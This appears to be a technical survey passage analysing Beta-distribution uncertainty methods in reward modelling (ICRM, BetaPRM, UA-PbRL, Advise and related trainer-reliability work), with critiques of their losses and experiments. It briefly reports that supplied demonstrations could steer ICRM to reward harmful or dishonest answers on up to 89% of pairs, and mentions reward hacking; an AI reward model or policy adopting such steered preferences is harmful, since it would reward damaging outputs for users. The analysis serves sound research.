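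The mean follows p, but the concentration is 2 + 1/λ for every p. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved this for a wide class of losses that includes this one. The table compares it with exact updating from a uniform prior, assuming all the pairs share one value of z.

| Labels for A | Exact posterior | Best output, λ = 0.1 |
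|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(11, 1) |
| 5 of 10 | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(6, 6) |
| 7 of 10 | Beta(8, 4) | Beta(8, 4) |
| 700 of 1,000 | Beta(701, 301) | Beta(8, 4) |

With λ = 0.1, the loss behaves as if there were ten labels, however many there actually were. The mean therefore reflects disagreement among labels, but the distribution doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. Like any estimate from label shares alone, the mean also can't distinguish contested pairs from annotators' errors.

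*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains why more data does not help. In ordinary Bayesian inference, one prior covers the whole dataset, and its influence fades as labels accumulate. Here the penalty applies to every training example, so it grows as fast as the evidence. Removing the penalty does not fix this, because the loss is then lowest at infinite concentration, even after a single label. Bengs and colleagues object that lowering the penalty's weight as the dataset grows controls the uncertainty "in an external way". ICRM's division by N is a similar schedule, but N is the number of demonstrations in the prompt and is unrelated to the number of training labels.

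A real network won't reach the best output everywhere, and where its mean is wrong, the loss can push its concentration up. Suppose the network gives a mean of 0.9 to a group of pairs on which the labels split evenly. With λ = 0.1 and the mean fixed at 0.9, the loss is lowest at a concentration of about 55, compared with 12 when the mean is right. A wide distribution around 0.9 puts some weight very close to 1, where a label for B has almost no probability, and this sharply lowers the average of the logarithm and so raises the loss.

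Shen and colleagues checked the theory by training image classifiers on datasets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They conclude that such a network is better understood as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes the concentration towards a fixed value on inputs like the training data and leaves it unconstrained elsewhere, so an unusually low value may mean that a pair is unlike anything in the training set. To get a concentration that reflects the amount of data, they trained several networks on random subsets and then trained another to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This method detected unfamiliar images and flagged wrong predictions better than the standard losses did, but it requires training many models.

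### What the ICRM experiments measured

The ICRM models are language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, trained on a public preference dataset with 1 to 16 demonstrations in each prompt. The 4-billion-parameter model was then tested on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs about chat, safety, code and mathematics, with demonstrations from the same subject as the test pair. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over four random selections of demonstrations, next to that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model given the same demonstrations.

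| Demonstrations | ICRM | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70.2 |
| 1 | 60.5 | 69.6 |
| 4 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| 8 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| 64 | 70.8 | 67.8 |

ICRM clearly uses the demonstrations and keeps improving beyond the 16 used in training. The ordinary model was trained without demonstrations, and adding them slightly worsens its performance. But ICRM needs 64 demonstrations to match the ordinary model's performance with none, and the remaining difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.0 between selections. This is good evidence that ICRM adapts, but it doesn't provide any evidence that ICRM judges better than the ordinary model where preferences are standard.

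Adaptation matters more when the preferences are unusual. When the demonstrations favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, ICRM followed them on up to 89% of test pairs. A reward model with fixed preferences can't do this. The paper acknowledges that this ability is also a risk, since whoever supplies the demonstrations can make the model reward harmful answers.

In another experiment, the developers varied the share of reversed demonstrations from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and measured how often ICRM chose the reversed answer on pairs about moral dilemmas. They call the model calibrated if the two percentages match. The average gap was 9.9 points with 8 demonstrations and 7.6 with 64. For every number of demonstrations tested, the gap was smaller than for a language model asked to judge the pairs directly.

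This is an odd standard of calibration for a model that outputs probabilities. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are reversed and the network gives the reversed answer a probability of 0.6 on every pair. It would then choose the reversed answer every time, for a gap of 40 points. A model whose probabilities matched all eleven shares in this way would have an average gap of about 20 points, more than twice ICRM's. The experiment shows that ICRM's choices shift gradually as the demonstrations change. It does not test whether z is near 0.6 when the mean is 0.6, and it does not use the concentration.

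The developers ran a similar test on a safety dataset to see which part of the method matters. They compared a Bradley–Terry model trained with demonstrations, the Beta loss without a divergence term, the Beta loss with that term at a constant weight of 0.1, and the full method, which gives the term a weight of λ/N. The figures are average gaps in percentage points.

| Training loss | 4 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
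|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| Beta, no divergence term | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Beta, constant weight | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Beta, weight λ/N | 24 | 13 | 10 |

Outputting a Beta distribution made almost no difference by itself; the gain came from the divergence term. Reducing that term's weight as N grows helped at 32 demonstrations and hurt at 4. Since the test depends only on the mean, a simpler method might do as well. For example, label smoothing can treat a label for A as a target probability of 11/12 instead of 1. For any mixture of labels, this gives a Bradley–Terry model the same best mean as the Beta loss with weight 0.1. Comparing the two methods would show whether the Beta distribution helps.

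### Confidence as part of the reward

Only the mathematics experiment uses the confidence score directly. ICRM's developers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to solve problems, rewarding each solution with softplus(s) × u. Eight pairs of right and wrong solutions to other problems served as demonstrations. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, the small model solved 37.2% before training. After training, it solved 53.8% with ICRM at λ = 0.1, 50.2% with ICRM at λ = 0.5, 51.4% with a larger Bradley–Terry reward model, and 50.4% with a program that checks the final answer.

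The eight demonstrations thus gave a usable reward for mathematics without access to the answers. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 500 problems, and ICRM beats the checking program at one value of λ but falls just short of it at the other.

The reward formula, which the developers call a heuristic, is also flawed because adding a constant to every u can change which answer gets the higher reward, even though it leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. For example, if two answers have utilities of 1 and 1.5 and softplus(s) values of 2 and 1, their rewards are 2 and 1.5. Subtracting 2 from both utilities changes the rewards to −2 and −0.5, so the second answer now has the higher reward. When utilities are negative, higher confidence lowers the reward.

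*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives a formula without this problem. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, a cautious policy should maximize m − v/(2β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change which policy is best. However, the formula needs a distribution over the reward of one answer, while ICRM's Beta distribution is over the preference between two. Hahami and colleagues also stress that subtracting the variance helps only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty. The concentration of ICRM's Beta distribution doesn't track that uncertainty at the optimum of ICRM's loss.

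### Counting successful continuations

BetaPRM, from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, is trained on data that can give more information about the concentration. It is a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. The score for a step is the probability that a language model continuing from there will reach the correct final answer. One can estimate this probability by generating several continuations and counting the successes. BetaPRM's training data has success counts out of 16 continuations for 3.2 million steps, from about 565,000 solutions to problems with images.

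For each step, the network outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which give a Beta distribution with a = μκ and b = (1−μ)κ. Averaging the binomial probability of K successes in N continuations over this distribution gives the beta-binomial likelihood,

P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + a, N − K + b) / B(a, b),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K of the N continuations and B is the beta function. Training maximizes the logarithm of P(K). ICRM's loss averages the logarithm of the probability, whereas this one takes the logarithm of the average, and the concentration behaves quite differently as a result. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the likelihood is as follows.

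| Predicted mean | Concentration 4 | Concentration 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |

A high concentration doubles the likelihood when the mean is right and divides it by almost 40 when the mean is badly wrong. The network therefore maximizes likelihood by outputting a high concentration only where its means tend to be accurate.

More precisely, κ describes steps that the network cannot tell apart. Suppose the network gives a mean of 0.6 to a large group of steps. If every step has a success probability of 0.6, the counts differ only through random variation across 16 draws, and a very high κ fits best. If half the steps have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, the counts vary much more, and a low κ fits better. The concentration κ is a learned estimate of how far the true probability may lie from the mean.

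With N = 1, the likelihood of a success is μ, which doesn't depend on κ, so a network can't learn the concentration κ from single preference labels this way. It could learn κ from data with several votes on each pair, and κ would then measure how much z varies among pairs that the network represents similarly.

One can also compute a posterior for each step directly from its count of successful continuations. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) does this by adding the successes and failures to the parameters of a Beta prior, so 12 successes out of 16 turn a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), into Beta(13, 5). With this prior, the posterior's concentration depends only on the number of continuations, so it is 18 for any step with 16 of them. This method needs continuations for every step it scores, while BetaPRM scores new steps without any.

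BetaPRM adds a second term to the loss, proportional to κ times the gap between μ and K/N, to lower the concentration κ where the prediction disagrees with the count. But K/N is noisy, so the gap is rarely zero even for a perfect prediction. It averages 0.10 at a true probability of 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.95. The term therefore lowers κ more than twice as strongly on even chances as on near-certain successes, even when the network predicts both perfectly. Adding the term still raised average accuracy by about one point in the single model tested.

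### Results with BetaPRM

In the main test, a process reward model had to pick one of 16 candidate solutions to each problem, all written by the same language model. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM picked a correct solution more often than a standard process reward model trained on the ratios K/N, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points depending on which of four language models the developers had fine-tuned. The two were about equally good at finding steps that people had marked as wrong.

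BetaPRM differs from the standard model in how it ranks solutions as well as in its loss. The standard model ranks them by average step score, and BetaPRM also subtracts a penalty for the share of steps whose Beta distribution is wide. The developers chose the penalty's two settings from a grid of 15 combinations. Better means, an informative concentration and the extra tuning could each account for part of BetaPRM's gain over the standard model.

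A second application uses the concentration to save computation. The system generates four solutions and stops if the best one's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds every other score plus its margin. Otherwise it takes the strongest of the other solutions, returns to its first weak step, or to its most uncertain step if none is weak, and generates four new continuations from there, up to 16 candidates in total. Across two reward models and four benchmarks, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating all 16 solutions at once, and accuracy rose in every case. Some of the increases are tiny. On OlympiadBench the scores are spaced two thirds of a point apart, which suggests about 150 problems, so the rise from 15.3% to 16.7% amounts to two more correct answers.

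To test whether the learned concentration κ matters, the developers ran the same procedure with a standard model, using √(μ(1−μ)) as its uncertainty. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. But √(μ(1−μ)) is the standard deviation of a Beta distribution with κ = 0, so the standard model's margins are much wider than BetaPRM's (2.2 times as wide when BetaPRM's κ is 4, for example). Running the standard model with a well-chosen constant κ would show how much of the improvement comes from learning κ for each step and how much from using margins of a sensible size.

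### Whose reliability?

The "reliability" in BetaPRM's title refers to the network's own predictions. No person judges the steps in its training data, so it has no annotator accuracy to estimate. The counts vary because continuations are sampled, and the size of this variation is known in advance because each count is a binomial draw. Errors in human labels are not guaranteed to follow a known distribution. An annotator who misunderstands the task can give the same wrong answer 16 times, and those answers would count as strong evidence under a beta-binomial likelihood.

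Even for sampled continuations, the estimate holds only for the language model that wrote them. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the error of a step's score into two parts. The first is the gap between the score and the success probability of the model that generated the training data. BetaPRM's concentration is designed to capture this gap. The second is the gap between that model's success probability and that of the model now solving the problem. BetaPRM cannot detect this second gap because its training counts all come from the first model.

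Qiao and colleagues tested an ordinary process reward model trained on the same dataset. Its errors were centred on zero for new problems of a familiar type and grew on a type of geometry problem left out of training. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems, because the weaker model often failed from positions where the stronger one would have succeeded. To correct this, they combine several reward models, using a network trained with an evidence lower bound to give more weight to those that best fit the counts for similar steps. A second, deliberately pessimistic adjustment then shifts weight towards the models with lower scores, by an amount that someone has to choose.

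## A Beta prior on win rates and a risk-averse policy

A Beta distribution can also describe the probability that a single piece of behaviour beats an average rival. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (UA-PbRL), a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and comparisons and cannot ask for more. The method addresses the uncertainty that arises when people have rarely compared a behaviour, so it has no term for annotator accuracy, η.

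Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long, predictable route or a short one over slippery ground. Runs along the long route are nearly identical, so a comparison involving one is evidence about all of them. Runs along the short route differ because the robot slips, so each kind appears in few comparisons, and a reward model may rate it highly on little evidence. Xu and colleagues made 5,000 comparisons of short segments in a small grid world with two such routes. About a tenth of the distinct segments appeared in three comparisons or fewer, while the most common appeared in 1,277.

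### From win rates to rewards

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so one can set the average reward to 0. A trajectory, meaning a recorded stretch of behaviour, with reward r then beats an average rival with probability φ = σ(r). UA-PbRL puts a Beta(a, b) prior on φ. Since it learns rewards, it needs the corresponding prior on r, which is the density of φ times dφ/dr = φ(1−φ):

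p(r) ∝ φ^(a−1) (1−φ)^(b−1) × φ(1−φ) = φ^a (1−φ)^b.

This is also the Bradley–Terry probability of a wins and b losses against an average rival. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets a = b = 1 and interprets this as two fictitious games, one won and one lost. The penalty in Crowd-BT has the same form, with an imaginary extra item as the opponent. Xu and colleagues let a and b vary across trajectories.

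The fictitious games keep reward estimates finite. Suppose a trajectory's only comparison is a win over an average rival. The likelihood φ increases with the reward r, so no finite reward maximizes it. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior density of r is proportional to φ²(1−φ), which peaks at φ = 2/3, where r = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

With several rivals, whose own rewards are also unknown, the peak has to be found by iteration. UA-PbRL adapts an update of Newman's. Writing s for e^r and s_j for the same quantity for rival j, it replaces s with

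[a/(s+1) + Σ s_j/(s+s_j)] / [b/(s+1) + Σ 1/(s+s_j)],

where the upper sum runs over the trajectory's wins and the lower one over its losses. In the example, s_j is 1 and there are no losses, so the update gives [2/(s+1)] / [1/(s+1)] = 2 in a single step from any starting value. If the rival had a reward of 1 instead, updates starting from r = 0 would give 0.90, 1.04 and then 1.06, where they settle. In Newman's tests with 1,000 simulated players and a Beta(1, 1) prior, this kind of update converged in 185 rounds on average, compared with 1,560 for the traditional algorithm.

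### Using the same comparisons twice

The simplest version of UA-PbRL finds a and b by counting a trajectory's wins and losses. With a starting prior of Beta(1, 1), this gives the ordinary posterior for the trajectory's win rate. But UA-PbRL then uses that posterior as the prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the same comparisons.

In the example, the single win turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(2, 1), which corresponds to φ²(1−φ) on the reward scale. Multiplying by φ again for the same win gives φ³(1−φ), which peaks at φ = 3/4, a reward of log 3, or 1.10. Counting the win twice therefore raises the reward from one comparison from 0.69 to 1.10, although the prior was meant to make the method cautious when there is little evidence. Double counting also makes the posterior too narrow. For seven wins and three losses against average rivals, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.65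 to 0.47.

Because the prior is based on counting wins, it also ignores the strength of a trajectory's rivals, which the likelihood takes into account. A trajectory with reward 1 beats an average rival 73% of the time, but if half its rivals have reward 3 and half have reward −3, it wins only 55% of its comparisons.

The double counting matters less when a neural network outputs a and b, because most of the evidence about a trajectory can then come from similar ones. Estimating a prior from related cases is common practice. Leaving a trajectory's own comparisons out of its prior would remove the double counting.

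### A minus sign in the objective

In continuous environments no two trajectories are alike, so Xu and colleagues train a network to output a and b for any trajectory. Its objective is an evidence lower bound with a Beta(1, 1) prior. Each win adds the average of log φ under the network's Beta distribution. A loss has probability 1−φ, so under a Bernoulli likelihood each loss would add the average of log(1−φ). The published formula instead subtracts the average of log φ.

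The difference is large. Suppose we sum the terms over a trajectory's m wins and n losses and give the divergence from the prior its full weight. The Bernoulli likelihood then leads to Beta(1+m, 1+n), whereas the published formula leads to Beta(1+m−n, 1) when it has a maximum.

| Record | Best output, adding log(1−φ) | Best output, subtracting log φ |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) |
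| 1 win | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(2, 1) |
| 1 loss | Beta(1, 2) | None; a falls towards zero |
| 5 wins, 5 losses | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(1, 1) |
| 7 wins, 3 losses | Beta(8, 4) | Beta(5, 1) |

Under the published formula, wins and losses cancel, so ten evenly split comparisons leave as much uncertainty as no comparisons at all. This defeats the purpose of the prior, which should reflect how often people have compared a trajectory. When losses outnumber wins, −log φ grows without limit as φ approaches zero, and the divergence is too weak to offset it. The minus sign may be a misprint, since the counting version correctly adds losses to b.

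Even with the sign corrected, the formula would have the same flaw as ICRM's loss, and only the counting version avoids it. The formula averages over comparisons and gives the divergence a weight of 0.1, so the best concentration is again 12, no matter how many times people compared the trajectory.

### The spread of the learned rewards

The reward model is a transformer that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over each step's reward. Training draws a reward for each step from this Gaussian, using the reparameterization trick, and sums the draws, discounting later steps, to get a trajectory reward. It then applies the update above K times and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the updated reward and the original draw.

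This loss pushes the standard deviation, which is meant to measure uncertainty about the reward, towards zero. For a single win over an average rival with a Beta(1, 1) prior, the update returns log 2 whatever reward was drawn. If the trajectory reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is (μ − log 2)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1.51. After 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons with average rivals, it would be only 0.06, but the expected loss would still be lowest at σ = 0.

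Xu and colleagues argue that K rounds do not quite reach the peak of the posterior, and that the remaining spread among the updated rewards carries information about the posterior's width. But with the rivals' rewards held fixed, every round brings the draws closer together, so the targets are always less spread out than the draws. Fitting the draws to the targets therefore still shrinks σ.

The trained models did show different spreads. In the first grid world, the standard deviation was about 0.002 along the safe route and mostly between 0.07 and 0.09 in the risky region. Unfinished training could produce this pattern. Visits to the risky region are scattered over more cells, so each cell's σ receives fewer updates and shrinks less. The spread would then still roughly indicate how rarely a cell is visited, but its size would depend on the learning rate and the length of training.

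Comparing the spread with known preference probabilities would help show whether it is calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that output confidence bounds, makes calibration an explicit goal. Xu and colleagues mainly tested the resulting policies.

### Maximizing the worst outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return, the total reward of an episode. UA-PbRL instead maximizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. Suppose the long route always returns 50, while the short one returns 70 in nine episodes out of ten and −60 in the tenth. The short route has the higher mean, 57, but its CVaR is −60, so a policy that maximizes CVaR takes the long route. (The paper's formal definition takes a supremum where returns require an infimum, and so describes the best tenth. The policy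 update uses the worst.)

A second network estimates CVaR by learning 32 quantiles of the return that follows each action. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a proof by Lim and Malik that choosing the action with the highest CVaR at each step optimizes neither the CVaR of the whole episode nor a version applied step by step. Xu and colleagues therefore adopt Lim and Malik's remedy, which keeps a running threshold. The threshold starts at the return that separates the worst tenth of episodes from the rest. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it just received, adjusts for discounting, and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new threshold. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik didn't prove that their procedure for learning the return distribution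 converges, and that errors in that distribution also distort the threshold.

A risk-averse policy can only avoid risks that its model contains. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this with a simulated car that plans from a fixed dataset in which one hazard appears only a few times. An agent that maximized CVaR under its best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe exactly when data on the hazard were scarce. An agent that considered a set of plausible probabilities avoided the hazard before the data contained any crash. UA-PbRL needs to model reward uncertainty for the same reason.

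However, UA-PbRL draws a new reward error at every step, which treats uncertainty about the reward as independent noise. If the reward model overestimates the reward for slippery ground, it does so on every visit. When the error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.08, the sum of eight independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.23, but one error repeated eight times gives 0.64. UA-PbRL may therefore underestimate the risk of a long stretch of unfamiliar behaviour.

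### Tests with noisy regions

Xu and colleagues built simulated mazes and robot tasks in which random noise disturbs the agent's movements inside a marked region. They trained one group of policies to cross the region and another to avoid it, and recorded trajectories from both. In the mazes, a program labeled the risky trajectory as preferred with probability 0.6. For two robots, an ant and a swimmer, it chose the segment with the higher true reward if the difference exceeded 10, and otherwise the one with more steps in the risky region. The labels thus encouraged risk, and the agent had to avoid it anyway to do well.

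Each maze had 30 recordings per policy and 2,000 comparisons, so an average recording supplied a segment about 67 times, regardless of its route. In these continuous tasks, recordings from the risky region rarely match each other closely, and the networks have to learn this by generalizing.

The researchers ran every method with four random seeds and 100 test episodes, and counted each time step inside the risky region as a violation. In the robot experiments, they also tested UA-PbRL with a Beta(1, 1) prior in place of the learned one, and with a policy that maximizes the mean. Plain preference learning has neither uncertain rewards nor a risk-averse policy.

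| Method | Ant: mean reward | Ant: worst tenth | Ant: violations | Swimmer: mean reward | Swimmer: worst tenth | Swimmer: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference learning | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 332.9 |
| UA-PbRL, uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252.4 |
| UA-PbRL, maximizing the mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 230.8 |
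| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

Learning the prior cut mean violations by about half, from 44.4 to 21.8 for the ant and from 252.4 to 113.6 for the swimmer. The standard deviations were at most 8 for the ant and 20 for the swimmer, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Without the risk-averse policy, the learned prior reduced the ant's violations much less.

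Mean reward was lower than with plain preference learning on both robots, though the gap of about 80 for the ant is within the variation between seeds. Average reward over the worst tenth of episodes improved by about 880 for the ant and 1,010 for the swimmer. CVaR is meant to trade some mean reward for better results in the worst episodes, as *RAMAC* (2025), another risk-averse method for fixed datasets, also notes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. A policy that accounts for the variance of the reward estimates is less likely to do worse than the starting model, but it can get a lower reward when those estimates are accurate.

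The ablation shows that the learned prior helps, but not why. The labels favour risky behaviour on close pairs, so the prior's mean should, if anything, have increased violations. This suggests that the prior helps through its effect on the spread of the rewards. But the learned prior also adds more fictitious games than Beta(1, 1) does, which changes the scale of the rewards. Giving every trajectory a prior with the average strength of the learned priors, or shuffling the learned priors among trajectories, would show whether it matters which trajectories get weak priors.

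The noise also makes the same behaviours both rare and dangerous, so an agent that simply avoids unfamiliar behaviour would do well in all these tasks. Such an agent might have chosen the dangerous route if most recordings had crossed the risky region and only a few had gone around it, but none of the experiments tests this case.

Results in the mazes varied more. UA-PbRL's result was clearest in the second maze, where mean violations fell from 121.2 with plain preference learning to 5.2. They fell from 272.7 to 86.1 in the first maze and from 71.1 to 27.7 in the third. Combining five reward models with a risk-averse policy is a fairer comparison, and that method averaged 172.3 violations in the first maze, 98.0 in the second and 53.7 in the third. In the first maze UA-PbRL's standard deviation was as large as its mean, and in the third its advantage over the five-model method could be due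 to chance.

Xu and colleagues also varied the risk level on the ant task. Violations rose from 19.1 at a level of 0.05 to 21.8 at 0.1, 30.1 at 0.2 and 53.2 at 1, where 1 means maximizing the mean. Reward in the worst tenth of episodes was highest at 0.1, so the most cautious setting, 0.05, avoided the region slightly more often but did not improve reward in those episodes.

### Human preferences and language models

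To test with real human labels, Xu and colleagues used public comparisons for two simulated walking robots, with two datasets for each. They added a penalty that applied with probability 0.1 whenever one robot ran too fast or the other leaned too far. UA-PbRL had the best worst-tenth reward on all four datasets and the best mean reward on three. On one dataset, its mean reward was 679 with no violations, compared with 518 and 10.7 for the risk-averse policy with five reward models, and 449 and 46.3 for plain preference learning.

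The comparisons come from the original tasks, which had no such penalties, so the people who made them presumably weren't judging that risk. UA-PbRL could avoid the penalized movements only as far as they were also unusual in the data, which is how the researchers explain its success. They did not test the uniform-prior version here, so we don't know how much the learned prior contributed to these results.

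The language-model test used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. The researchers trained both models on 10,000 comparisons that people had labelled with safety as the priority, selected so that safe answers outnumbered harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers before and after training on 280 prompts in 14 categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), the third method, models hidden differences between annotators.

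| Method | TinyLlama | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| DPL | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| UA-PbRL | 61.1 | 65.7 |

With 280 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. UA-PbRL's lead over DPL is one prompt for TinyLlama and eight for Llama 3, too small to show which method is better. Its lead over ordinary RLHF is 22 prompts for TinyLlama and 18 for Llama 3, which suggests an advantage but is not conclusive. As in the mazes, the design makes harmful behaviour rare. A cautious model may also do better by refusing more often. In the one example the paper prints, the ordinary RLHF model gave advice on forging identity documents, while the UA-PbRL model declined and suggested asking on Quora or Reddit.

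### Rare comparisons and unreliable annotators

None of these experiments varied the reliability of annotators. The robot labels followed a fixed rule, so the same pair always received the same label. The human labels probably contain mistakes, but Xu and colleagues did not measure these mistakes or compare careful annotators with careless ones.

Their closest test of how conflicting labels affect the spread was in the grid worlds, where they raised the probability of preferring the risky route from 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.8, half as many labels contradict the majority as at 0.6. The mean rewards of the two routes moved further apart, but the difference in their spread stayed about the same. The spread thus seems to depend on how the recordings are distributed and only slightly on how often labels conflict.

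With a careless annotator, more comparisons would narrow the counting version's Beta distribution around the wrong win rate. Suppose a trajectory should beat average rivals 90% of the time, but the annotator is right only 70% of the time. The trajectory then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of its comparisons. After a thousand comparisons, the Beta distribution is concentrated near 0.66, which implies a reward of about 0.7 instead of 2.2. The method assigns this estimate low uncertainty because people compared the trajectory often.

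Xu and colleagues have described the source of the uncertainty in different ways. A workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue et al., 2024), attributed it to people's diverse backgrounds rather than to rare comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu et al., 2025), a follow-up that shares two of the authors, returns to that explanation and uses a Beta prior to limit the influence of inconsistent preferences across groups of users. But a win rate combines the effects of rare comparisons, differences in taste and mistakes in one number, and a Beta prior on it cannot separate them.

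*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates the two sources of uncertainty separately. It measures ignorance by the disagreement among several value estimates and label noise by the variability among annotators, then discounts rewards for both. As annotation noise rose from 10% to 30%, safety violations stayed near zero under this method, while those of the competing methods rose almost in proportion to the noise. However, the noise was Gaussian, which differs from the error of an annotator choosing the wrong option.

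## Agents that rate their trainers while they learn

A reinforcement-learning agent can estimate how accurate its trainers are while it is still learning the task. The estimates affect what the agent does next, and so what the trainers see and label. In most of this work, a trainer watches the agent and labels one action in one situation, or state, as "right" or "wrong", rather than comparing alternatives. The agent usually also receives a reward from its environment, so the labels speed up learning without having to define the goal.

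### From "right" and "wrong" to a policy

Advise, the algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), has one trainer, whose labels are correct with a known probability C. This "consistency" is the same quantity as the accuracy η. Advise assumes that exactly one action is best in each state. If n is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the labels give that action a weight proportional to

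(C / (1 − C))^n.

Advise multiplies this weight by the action's probability under the agent's own learning, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each net "right" label multiplies the action's odds by 1.5 if C is 0.6, and by 9 if C is 0.9. The table shows the probability of one of four actions that were equally likely before the labels.

| Net "right" labels | C = 0.6 | C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
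| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.9995 |

Earlier methods turned a "right" label into a bonus whose size someone had to choose for each task. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three such methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise achieved 77% of the possible improvement over an agent without labels in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger, while the best of the other methods achieved 58% and 16%. With labels on half the actions and C = 0.8, Advise achieved 22% in Frogger, against 9% for the best other method, but only 13% in Pac-Man, against 25%.

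In these tests, the researchers gave Advise the true value of C. When the true value was 0.8 but they gave Advise 0.55, the labels hardly helped. A value of 1 made learning faster than the correct value did, at least in these two games. Setting C to 1 is risky when labels are rare, because a single mistaken "wrong" then rules out the best action until another label cancels it.

### Several trainers of unknown skill

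Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to several trainers and estimated each trainer's consistency, C, during training. Expectation–maximization (EM) estimates a trainer's consistency for each action in each state, and a running average combines these estimates into one number per trainer.

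In a test of the method on Pac-Man, eight simulated trainers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9 each labelled about a fifth of the actions. The agent's estimates of their consistencies converged to the true values, and it learned faster than an agent that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. With a single trainer, a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as 0.8, because the agent could reverse the labels.

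The EM step has no prior on the trainer's reliability, C, so a single label can make the estimate misleading. The first round starts from C = 0.5, so after one "right" label the estimate equals the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the action. For a new agent with four equally likely actions, that probability is 0.25, so a trainer who correctly praised the best action is initially estimated to be wrong three times out of four.

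Yamagata and colleagues limit the damage that early estimates do to the running average by giving them little weight. They weight each estimate by the number of labels it is based on and by the size of the agent's learned values, which start near zero. The weight of past evidence also shrinks by 2% at every update, so it halves after about 34 updates.

### A Beta prior for each trainer

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) replaced the single estimate with a Beta distribution for each trainer. Their approximate posterior has two kinds of factor, one for which action is best in a state and one for each trainer's consistency. They fit these with the alternating updates described earlier, except that the agent's own policy now supplies the prior on the right answer. For action i in a given state,

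log q(i is best) = log π(i) + Σ_k n_k(i) [ψ(a_k) − ψ(b_k)] + constant,

where π(i) is the probability under the policy learned from the environment's reward, n_k(i) is trainer k's net number of "right" labels for the action, and Beta(a_k, b_k) is the current distribution of that trainer's consistency. When the updates have converged, the agent picks each action with the probability that it is best.

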